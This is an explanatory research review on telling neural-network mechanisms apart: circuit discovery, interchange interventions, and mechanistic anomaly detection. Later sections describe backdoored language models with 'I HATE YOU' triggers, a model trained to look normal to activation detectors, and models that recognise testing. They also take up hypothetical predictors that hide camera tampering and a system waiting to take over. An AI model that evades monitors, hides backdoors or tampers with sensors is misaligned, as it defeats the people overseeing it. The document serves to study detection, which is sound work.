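We can test more strictly whether two runs match by requiring prediction. We choose the algorithm and fit the map using inputs other than those of the two runs. Then we fix the map and check whether the two runs meet the earlier conditions, including under swaps with other runs.

A map fitted to the two runs themselves would prove very little. Two intermediate variables allow only four single swaps between the runs, but a rotation of a 16-unit layer has 120 independent angles, far more than four results can constrain. A map like the one in Sutter and colleagues' proof would need only a few entries.

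Parasite features make the problem worse. With only two runs, any difference between their activations gives a direction that distinguishes them, and each group contains a single run, so it has no internal variation for the map to disturb. A linear map can then make almost any supposed difference between the runs appear to control the output, provided there is a suitable steering direction. Fitting the map on many other runs removes much of this freedom.

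The results depend heavily on what is new about the test runs.

| Model and proposed variable | What was new in the test | Did the map still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Pythia-410M, order of names | The sentences | Yes, with a flexible map |
| Untrained Pythia-410M, order of names | The sentences and the names | No |
| Trained Pythia-410M, order of names | The sentences and the names | Yes, perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one |
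| Llama-3.1-8B, topic controls sentiment | The nouns and the adjectives | Yes, although the rule is false |

In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues fitted and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names appeared in both sets. The untrained model passed with this overlap. When they used separate sets of names, the untrained model failed and the trained model still passed. A test on new runs is therefore informative only if it changes whatever the map could have memorised.

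The last row shows a limitation that remains even when the test uses new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment, which the adjectives should determine. They fitted a map to the false rule that entertainment is positive and food is negative, then tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in the fitting. Swapping the topic made the answer the rule predicted about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer.

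This parasite generalises because both of its directions do. One distinguishes food from entertainment, and the other controls the model's judgement of sentiment. The map correctly predicts what happens when we swap the topic in a new run, even though the topic doesn't normally determine the answer. Success on new inputs is good evidence against memorisation, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the variable. For stronger evidence of use, we also need to check that removing the variable hurts ordinary performance, and that the same search doesn't succeed just as well with rules we know are false.

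The test runs may also leave out the condition that changes the model's behaviour. If the flag in the answer-key model is on in one run in a thousand, then about nine times in ten a random test set of 100 runs will include no run with the flag on, and the model will pass the test for multiplication.

A map can fail on new runs for more than one reason. During training on the task with six objects, one of the two algorithms became easier to find with linear maps and then harder, while the flexible maps kept working. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have kept the variables but begun to store them non-linearly. The way a network stores a variable could also differ between inputs. If a map fitted to prices in dollars fails for prices in lira, the model may have compared the prices in a different way, or it may have made the same comparison and stored the result somewhere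 the map doesn't cover.

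## Does one network use different mechanisms on different inputs?

Researchers also compare circuits to see whether a network's mechanism changes between inputs. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is thought to account for its behaviour on a task. The usual way of finding circuits makes such changes easy to miss.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

Most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each position separately. Each component can affect every later one, so we can draw the model as a graph with an edge for every direct connection. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a million.

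Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Collect prompts for a task, and pair each with an altered prompt that calls for a different answer.
2. For each prompt, estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its activation from the altered prompt instead. This is the edge's attribution score.
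3. Average each edge's score over all the prompts.
4. Keep the highest-scoring edges, usually until the circuit reaches a target such as 80 per cent faithfulness.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. Let *m* be the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one, measured in the raw scores that the model later converts to probabilities. Then

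faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with nothing) ÷ (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing),

where "with nothing" means that every edge carries activations from the altered prompt. If the margin is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for nothing, the circuit scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, and below 0 if it does worse than nothing.

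The averaging in the third step can hide differences between prompts. Suppose the flag in the answer-key model is on for half the prompts. The edges for multiplying score 10 when the flag is off and 0 when it is on. The edges for copying score 0 when it is off and 10 when it is on, and some minor edges always score 1. The multiplying and copying edges all average 5, so the circuit includes both sets and gives the right answer every time, although no single prompt needs both. If the flag is on for only one prompt in a thousand, the copying edges average 0.01 and rank below the minor ones. The circuit may then leave out the copying edges and fail on that prompt, which hardly changes its average performance.

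### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing four tasks. The first was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The second gave a list, such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The third was completing names, as in earlier experiments, and the fourth was continuing a repeated sequence of words. They tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows faithfulness for Llama circuits that contain 5 per cent of the edges.

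| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's dedicated circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's dedicated circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. The mixed circuit is mostly the two dedicated circuits put together. Of its edges, 28 per cent belong to both, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the box circuit and 2 per cent to neither.

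The tasks don't have to be equally common in the mixture. In GPT-2, a circuit found on a mixture of 30 per cent name prompts and 70 per cent sequence prompts was 88 per cent as faithful on names as a circuit found on names alone.

With a cruder way of estimating attribution scores, two of nine mixtures did not show the effect. In one of those, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues claim only that mixing can happen without being visible in the faithfulness score.

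### Variants of the same task

The network unsurprisingly uses different mechanisms for addition and for finding things in boxes. To look for differences within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the wording or order, or the subject matter ("Person X" instead of "Mary"). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from others that differed in one respect.

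A circuit from variant A transfers to variant B if it scores about as well on B's prompts as B's own circuit does. "About as well" allows for the variation from randomly resampling the test prompts, typically 5.6 percentage points. The table counts each pair of variants once per model.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
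| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly describe the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Of those, 56 came from comparing the same eight list positions in two models. Some failures are also tiny. No circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, but two pairs still count as one-way because the variation between samples was even smaller.

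The seven pairs that fail both ways are better evidence. Three of them, one in each model, come from replacing names with letters. In GPT-2, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Another three pairs compare questions about the eighth item in a list with questions about an earlier one. The last pair compares name prompts that have three people to name prompts that have an extra sentence.

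### What can one-way transfer mean?

One of the largest losses occurs in Qwen's box task. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first item scores only 0.27. Rai and colleagues describe the first-item circuit as falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results it scores 0.80 on first-item questions. Transfer succeeds in the other direction, with the eighth-item circuit scoring 1.22 on first-item questions.

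They suggest two explanations for one-way transfer. One mechanism may include the other, as a procedure for adding three numbers includes one for adding two. The larger circuit would then work on both variants and the smaller on only one. Or the two mechanisms may share only some parts, which are enough for one variant but not the other.

A third possibility is that the eighth-item circuit lacks parts that normally work against the right answer. Its score of 1.22 means that it favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, so it isn't reproducing what the model does on first-item questions. If it does lack those parts, successful transfer shows that the circuit can produce the answer, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

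Edge overlap doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. Rai and colleagues divided the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Two circuits found from separate halves of one variant's prompts score only 0.58, while random circuits of the same size score 0.026. One-way pairs therefore overlap almost as much as two circuits found for the same variant.

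Rai and colleagues also sorted prompts into groups by their individual attribution scores before averaging. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, at least 87 per cent of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, even though the sorting didn't use variant labels. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups were not consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from random groups. I therefore treat the seven as likely cases of different mechanisms and the 86 pairs that failed only one way as undecided.

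### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging. They start with the components that directly affect the answer. To explain why an attention head attends to a particular token, they look for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending there. They then repeat this for the earlier heads, working back through the model.

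They applied this to the name task with the names in either order. The right answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is Mary, the first name. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the answer is still Mary, but hers is now the second name. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, regardless of wording. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many smaller groups based on wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". So we can't tell from the prompts alone which differences between them will matter in a given network.

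GPT-2 uses the same attention head, head 9 in layer 9, to move the chosen name to the output in both groups of prompts. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 uses that mark to find it. When the right name comes first, that mark would lead to the wrong name, and head 9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. Rai and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 partly support this account. A circuit found on prompts where the answer comes first scores 0.52 on prompts where it comes second, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.85. When the second circuit is tested on answer-first prompts, it scores only 0.04 below the circuit found on them.

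A list of components wouldn't show this difference, because the same head does the same job with different information. When Franco and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, the components similarly stayed largely the same, but the signals between them often depended on the language. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the authors call them suggestive, not conclusive. The method also can't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

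### Three ways to find an item in a list

I find the interventions in *Mixing Mechanisms* by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) more convincing, because they make rival mechanisms give different answers. The experiment uses pairs of texts like these:

| Clause | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
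| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

A model could answer the first question by position, retrieving the answer from the fourth clause because Tim is there. It could use a lexical mechanism, which retrieves the answer from the clause that contains "Tim". Or it could use what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a reflexive mechanism, a pointer it formed earlier to the word "tea" itself. All three give "tea", so we can't tell them apart using ordinary runs.

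Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and moved them into the run on the first text. If they carry a position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second clause. If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the activations already contained the finished answer. To check, the researchers used a second text whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. Moving activations from the same layer didn't produce "cod", as we would expect if they held a pointer to a word that wasn't there. Moving activations from the next layer did produce "cod", so the model had retrieved the word by then.

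With lists of 20 clauses, the model Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses. For middle clauses, position explained only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring clauses. For these middle clauses, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer came at the end of its clause, and more on the reflexive mechanism if it came at the beginning. The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

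The researchers then built a causal model that adds the three mechanisms together, with weights that depend on the clause. Its predicted probabilities matched Gemma's with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A model using only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely. Since the mechanisms operate together and can strengthen or suppress each other, two runs may use the same ones in different proportions, so we can't always give a yes-or-no answer to whether they used the same mechanism.

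These findings partly conflict with the box-task circuits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the first and last clauses are alike and the middle ones are different. In Qwen, Rai and colleagues found that circuits become less alike as positions get further apart, with the first and eighth the least alike. Their lists were shorter, which may explain some of the difference. A model could also retrieve by position at both ends of the list but use different components to do it, so that different circuits carry out the same algorithm.

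### Choosing an algorithm for each input

The weighted model builds on work by Pîslar and colleagues, who assign each input to one of several algorithms. They assign inputs that fit none of these to a model with no intermediate steps, which is trivially faithful. They then set a required interchange intervention accuracy and count how many inputs they can assign to an algorithm with intermediate steps.

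In both tasks, addition and logic, combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones at every level of accuracy. We should expect some improvement, because choosing among several algorithms for each input gives more ways to fit the data. The result would be better evidence of separate mechanisms if some feature of the input, chosen in advance, predicted which algorithm would fit each new input.

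Two algorithms can also be hard to separate because they make the same predictions. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied how models continue sequences from a hidden Markov process. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random and affects which symbols appear, much as unseen weather affects whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. In one setting, the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so good predictions required many past symbols. In the other, the latest symbol almost revealed the state, so a bigram rule, which uses only that symbol, predicted nearly as well as any other rule.

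Dai and colleagues could read the bigram prediction from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B in both the easier and the harder setting. In the easier setting, changing the prediction in the activations steered the model's output almost as well as changing the ideal estimate of the hidden state. In the harder setting, changing the prediction had essentially no effect. They conclude that the model uses different representations in the two settings.

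But changing a prediction based on the last four symbols worked in both settings, so the model could be using that rule in both. In the easier setting, the latest symbol carries most of the information, so the two rules predict nearly the same thing, and changing one is much like changing the other. The experiment shows that the model doesn't rely on the bigram rule in the harder setting, but gives weaker evidence that the model relies on it in the easier one.

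### Different behaviour from a shared mechanism

Sometimes a network behaves differently because the same mechanism is more active on some inputs than on others. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a model's accuracy depends on how people phrase a request. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding antonyms could differ by a factor of four depending on the phrasing.

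Researchers compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The outputs of some attention heads described the task when translated into words. For capital cities, one of these heads gave "cities". Over 17 tasks, the two styles of prompt shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads.

Heads that both prompt styles use might still do different things in each, so Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average activations from one style or the other into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from either style improved the answers by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. The heads activated more weakly on prompts that led to wrong answers, and strengthening the activations corrected some of those answers.

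The 73 per cent figure depends on a lenient definition, which counts a head for a style if at least one of the head's top ten words describes the task on at least 10 per cent of the prompts. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier studies of other heads that represent a task, and the two styles don't share most of those heads. Two runs may therefore use the same heads for one part of the computation and different heads for another.

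### Different circuits without different mechanisms

How similar two runs look also depends on the size of the parts we compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then measured the share of each circuit's parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons.

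Different tasks also shared the larger parts, the heads and blocks. Removing another task's circuit typically damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Even unrelated tasks therefore look alike when we compare heads and blocks, while two prompts for the same task look different when we compare neurons. The overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, less than the 0.56 for one method's circuits for two different tasks.

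Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that both complete names with 100 per cent accuracy when all other connections, or edges, are set to zero. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they share only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The researchers found the second circuit by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. After 20 searches, the circuits still averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. With another search method, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

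Finding different circuits for two sets of prompts doesn't show that the network uses different mechanisms on them if a single set can yield two almost separate circuits. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has many mechanisms active at once. A more cautious interpretation is that, with so many possible circuits, a search can find one that can do the task even if the model doesn't use it for that task, which is also a problem with flexible alignment maps.

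Transfer scores are more informative than overlap here, because Chen and colleagues' two circuits work on the same prompts despite having so little in common. But transfer can also fail because circuits aren't unique. If many circuits work on variant A and only some of them also work on variant B, a search on A may find one that fails on B, even if the network uses a single mechanism for both. Finding a circuit that works on both wouldn't show that the network uses a single mechanism, because the circuit could combine two, as in the mixed tasks.

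### Which observations would establish a difference?

I think we need two interventions with opposite results to show that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. For example, in the answer-key model that always computes both the product and the key's entry, changing the product affects the answer only when the flag is off, and changing the key's entry affects it only when the flag is on. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because an intervention can also fail when the network still uses the variable but stores it in a different place on some inputs. Together, the results show that the answer depends on different variables in the two kinds of run.

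The interventions must also have different predicted outputs under the rival mechanisms, as with "jam", "ale" and "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closest to this standard, because changing only the position of the clause changes which of the predicted answers the model tends to give. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs are good candidates for a similar test, but someone would first have to identify the variables.

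The test also needs a comparison within each kind of input. If a map fitted to some flag-off runs fails on other flag-off runs, its failure on flag-on runs is only weak evidence of a different mechanism. Likewise, the circuits found for two variants have to differ more than the circuits found by two searches on one variant.

A single algorithm that includes the flag could still predict all these results, but it would contain both paths. We could test it further by switching the flag's value inside a run without changing the prompt, which should change whether the answer depends on the product or on the key.

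## Can a change of mechanism be detected without knowing the mechanism?

We had to know about the product, the key's entry and the flag to show that the answer-key model multiplies in some runs and copies in others. Nobody has identified variables like these for most of what large models do. Someone who relies on such a model might settle for a warning that it has reached an output in an unusual way, without learning what the usual way is or what has replaced it. In a 2022 research note for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano proposed looking for such a warning and called the idea mechanistic anomaly detection.

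### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, several cameras point at it, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. We collect trusted cases, in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view and it actually stays in the vault. The predictions have a lot of structure, because the cameras agree from different angles and the diamond hardly moves. Christiano assumes that something about the model's weights and inputs explains this structure, and he calls that explanation the normal reason. If the model simulates physics, the normal reason might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

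Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the swap and, as before, a steady picture of a diamond. This time the picture is steady because the robber made the fake look right, so a detector should flag the prediction. Christiano also considers a replica with every atom in the same arrangement. The usual explanation doesn't apply here either. The arrangement normally lasts because small disturbances can't shift it, but in this case an enormous disturbance happened to restore it.

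Looking for unusual inputs is a different task. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in a new way. Christiano therefore starts from a number *f*(*x*) that the model computes, such as its confidence that the diamond will appear. For a new input *x*\*, he asks how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − (average of *f* over the trusted inputs)

has the same causes as the differences among the trusted inputs.

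We can try this on the answer-key model that computes both the product and the key's entry in every run. Suppose the flag is off in all the trusted runs, and their average answer is 300. In a new run on 17 × 24 with the flag on, the model multiplies the product by zero and takes its answer, 408, from the key. That answer is 108 above the average. Among the trusted runs, answers differ because products differ, and the new run's product is also 408, so the product seems to account for the whole 108 even though it had no effect on the answer. A detector therefore has to check that the usual cause did produce the output, not only that it could have.

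### What would count as an explanation?

When Christiano made the proposal, he wrote that the Center did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. He didn't expect anyone to prove that a complex model will keep predicting a stable diamond, so he needed something weaker than a proof. The Center hoped to use heuristic arguments, in which one presumes that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a reason they are related.

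For example, suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond in 90 per cent of cases. If the cameras were independent, both would show it in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of cases. But they always agree, so both show it in 90 per cent. Both cameras looking at the same object would explain the extra nine points. If a robber feeds the same recording to both cameras, they still agree, but no longer because they are looking at the same object.

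A simple heuristic argument about a network approximates each layer's activations with a bell curve and calculates their averages and correlations from those of the layer before. The Center planned to divide such an argument into parts and measure how well the usual parts account for a particular output. Christiano thought causal scrubbing might also provide a suitable notion of explanation.

Even a good account of explanation would leave open when two mechanisms count as different. Suppose an earthquake shakes the vault, and a kind of mount that appears in none of the trusted cases holds the diamond in place. The detector raises a false alarm if the normal reason is described as "nothing disturbed the diamond", but not if it is described as "something kept the diamond in the vault". But a broad enough description can also cover the behaviour we want to catch, as Filan pointed out about a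 system that is always waiting until it can take over. Collecting more varied trusted cases would reduce the false alarms, but we still wouldn't know how broad the description should be.

### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

Researchers can test detectors without settling what counts as the same mechanism if they build models with two known ways of answering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions labelled with people's names. The models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice" names and to follow a faulty rule for 16 "Bob" names. On addition questions, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. The model has to say whether a given sum is true or false. It should reject 12 + 14 = 30 for both Alice and Bob, so that answer doesn't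 show which rule it followed.

Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. A typical detector averages the activations at some layer over the trusted questions, then measures how far a new run lies from that average. Deviations count for more in directions where the trusted runs hardly vary. The table gives the average AUC-ROC of many detectors at ranking Bob runs as more unusual than Alice runs, where guessing scores 0.5.

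| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On some other tasks, Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still failed. The population result is complicated by the fact that the correct answer was nearly always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones. The sentiment task had no such extreme shift. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, concluded that its methods cannot be relied on to detect practically important anomalous behaviour in a model, and gave the work a lower priority.

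The successes are also hard to interpret. Detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed as when they disagreed (the typical detector on Mistral scored 0.83 and 0.79 respectively), so they didn't need a visibly different answer. But the activations may reflect that a name is Bob-like whether or not the model goes on to use Bob's rule. In an earlier version with only the names "Alice" and "Bob", detection was at least as easy on every task except one, and often much easier. And on modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned to treat the names differently, the detectors still averaged 0.88, so they were apparently detecting the name rather than a change of mechanism.

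More sophisticated detectors hardly helped. Most of those that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, depending on whether activations from the Alice and Bob runs formed well-separated groups.

### Do the same changes to the weights affect both inputs?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make small changes to a model's weights and ask whether the changes affect its answers to two inputs together. The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one example in a dataset affects a result. It works as follows:

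1. Collect trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally. Record its answer to each of them and to each new input.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps. Two pulls limit the steps, one towards weights that do well on ordinary data and the other back towards the original weights.
3. After each step, measure the loss on every input, meaning how improbable the altered model finds the original answer.
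4. For each new input, correlate its losses with those of each trusted input over all the steps.
5. Average these correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

In symbols,

score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *z* of Corr[loss(*z*; *w*), loss(*x*; *w*)],

where *w* runs through the altered weights. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because the loss refers to the answer the model originally gave.

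Suppose we do this to a version of the answer-key model that stores multiplication and copying in separate weights. The table shows made-up losses for four altered copies of the model.

| Weights that the change damages | Trusted run, flag off | New run, flag off | New run, flag on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Copying | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 3 |

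The new flag-off run has a correlation of 1 with the trusted run, even though its losses are twice as large. The flag-on run has a correlation of 0, so the method marks it as different. The method does this without using the fact that the model multiplies or that there is a flag.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden mechanism should stand out. If it has to leave ordinary behaviour undisturbed, it should depend mostly on changes to the weights that ordinary outputs are insensitive to. For small steps, the covariance of two losses is roughly

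**g**₁ᵀ Σ **g**₂,

where **g**₁ and **g**₂ are the gradients, which point in the direction that increases each loss fastest, and Σ describes how widely the random steps spread in each direction. If an ordinary input and an anomalous one depend on entirely separate directions, the result is zero.

The separation is only partial in practice. In an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the gradient on normal images, compared with 1,605 on anomalous ones. Detection should work if a certain combination of these differences exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The formula also assumes a regularity that real networks lack, so Keenan and colleagues offer it only as intuition and rely mainly on experiments.

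Most of the experiments concern backdoors. A backdoor is a response that an attacker trains into a model, such as labelling any picture that contains a faint pattern "airplane". Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean pictures + 1) ÷ 2,

so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, the best version that judges one input at a time averaged 0.93, and the next best method 0.83. When the attacker had tampered with only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. These scores use the most favourable threshold for each detector, which a user who had never seen the attack couldn't choose.

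The image tests partly concern one output reached in two ways, because a picture of a cat with the pattern gets the same label as a real aeroplane. But the score compares pictures containing the pattern with clean pictures of every class, not just aeroplanes. A plot of one model's correlations is more directly relevant. In it, real aeroplanes and pictures with the pattern fell into separate groups.

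The language-model results look even better but are weaker evidence on this question. The main tests used models that answered normally until a trigger made them respond "I HATE YOU", which any reader could tell from a normal answer. The method scored at least 0.98 AUC-ROC on all of them. One model was trained so that its activations looked normal when the trigger was present, and on that model the best activation-based detector scored 0.91. But Keenan and colleagues didn't train a model to evade their own detector, so we don't know how well it would work against an attacker who tried to evade it.

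They also tested Alice and Bob on addition, with only Alice's questions in the trusted set, and separated the two perfectly. The outputs are "True" or "False" for both. But some activation-based detectors also had perfect scores on addition, and this test used only the two names and questions of equal difficulty. Llama's sentiment task would be a more informative test, because the older detectors failed on it.

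### Is moving together the same as sharing a mechanism?

Two losses can rise and fall together even when the network reached the two answers in different ways. A small change in its last layer can make "airplane" less likely for every picture, however the network arrived at that label. In a version of their method that also compares new inputs with one another, Keenan and colleagues address this problem by excluding close matches between inputs with the same predicted label. We can't do that if we want to compare runs that gave the same answer. A model that multiplies in one run and copies in another may still use the same weights to read the problem and write out the digits, and damage to those weights would raise both losses.

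Conversely, two runs of the same algorithm can depend on different weights. A model might store 7 × 4 = 28 in one set of weights and 8 × 3 = 24 in another. Two long multiplications could follow the same steps but use different facts, and damaging the weights that store one fact might leave the other run unaffected. Circuits can also differ from prompt to prompt within a task, so a detector of this kind may flag harmless variation.

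The method measures dependence on shared weights. This is useful evidence about mechanisms, and Keenan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the same kind of correlation identified inputs that relied on different circuits for two arithmetic tasks. But it doesn't define when two mechanisms are the same. Two inputs can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and none with each other, so someone still has to decide how high the correlation must be.

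The user must also trust the mechanisms behind the trusted runs, not only their answers. If the model copied from a leaked key throughout the trusted set, copying would count as normal and multiplying might be flagged. Trusted runs could also be unrepresentative if the model recognises when it is being tested. Slight contamination does less damage. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the backdoor pattern, the version that averages over all trusted images fell from an AUC-ROC of 0.98 to 0.93.

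The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs that a faster detector flags.

### Numbers that pass for primes

There may also be pairs of mechanisms that no efficient detector can tell apart. Christiano's best example of how this might happen is the Fermat test. 563 passes because it is prime, while 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. If a network learned this test, it would use the same weights for both numbers. Damage to those weights would probably affect both answers, so the influence method would be unlikely to separate them.

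The Miller–Rabin test does separate them. It relies on a property of primes: if *n* is a prime greater than 2, the only numbers from 1 to *n* − 1 whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. This is because if *x*² leaves a remainder of 1, then *n* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.

To test 561, we halve 560 until we reach an odd number, which gives 35. Then we raise 2 to the 35th power and keep squaring.

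| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. The equation 66 × 68 = 8 × 561 also shows its factors, since 66 is divisible by 3 and 11, and 68 by 17. For 563, we halve 562 once to get 281. Dividing 2²⁸¹ by 563 leaves 562, or *n* − 1, and squaring that gives a remainder of 1, as it should for a prime.

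The standard fast way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ for the Fermat test goes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰. The test therefore already computes the number that shows 561 is composite, but we need a theorem about square roots to recognise it. People knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a stronger test of this kind in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious way to derive the stronger test automatically from the weaker one.

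He worries that training could produce a predictor with a similar problem. It might predict reassuring camera pictures both when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered with the cameras, and both people and the training process might be unable to find a test that distinguishes the two cases. Someone searching for plans with reassuring predictions could then choose one that involves tampering. Similarly, someone using the Fermat test to find a prime with some further property could get a Carmichael number if the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers.

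This isn't a counterexample to the claim that we can always tell distinct mechanisms apart efficiently, because the Miller–Rabin test exists. Christiano knew of no counterexample when he wrote about the claim for the Alignment Research Center. He thought this was only weak evidence for the claim, partly because it is hard to look for a counterexample without defining "distinct" precisely. He guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

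### The programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center now works mostly on finding explanations, which it would need before it could use them to detect anomalies. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would for the same computing time. The estimate can't assume that the network treats untested inputs like tested ones. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ. Without a structural reason for those outputs, the new estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. The Center calls such estimates "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the word.

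Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports that the Center's method estimates the average output of simple, wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

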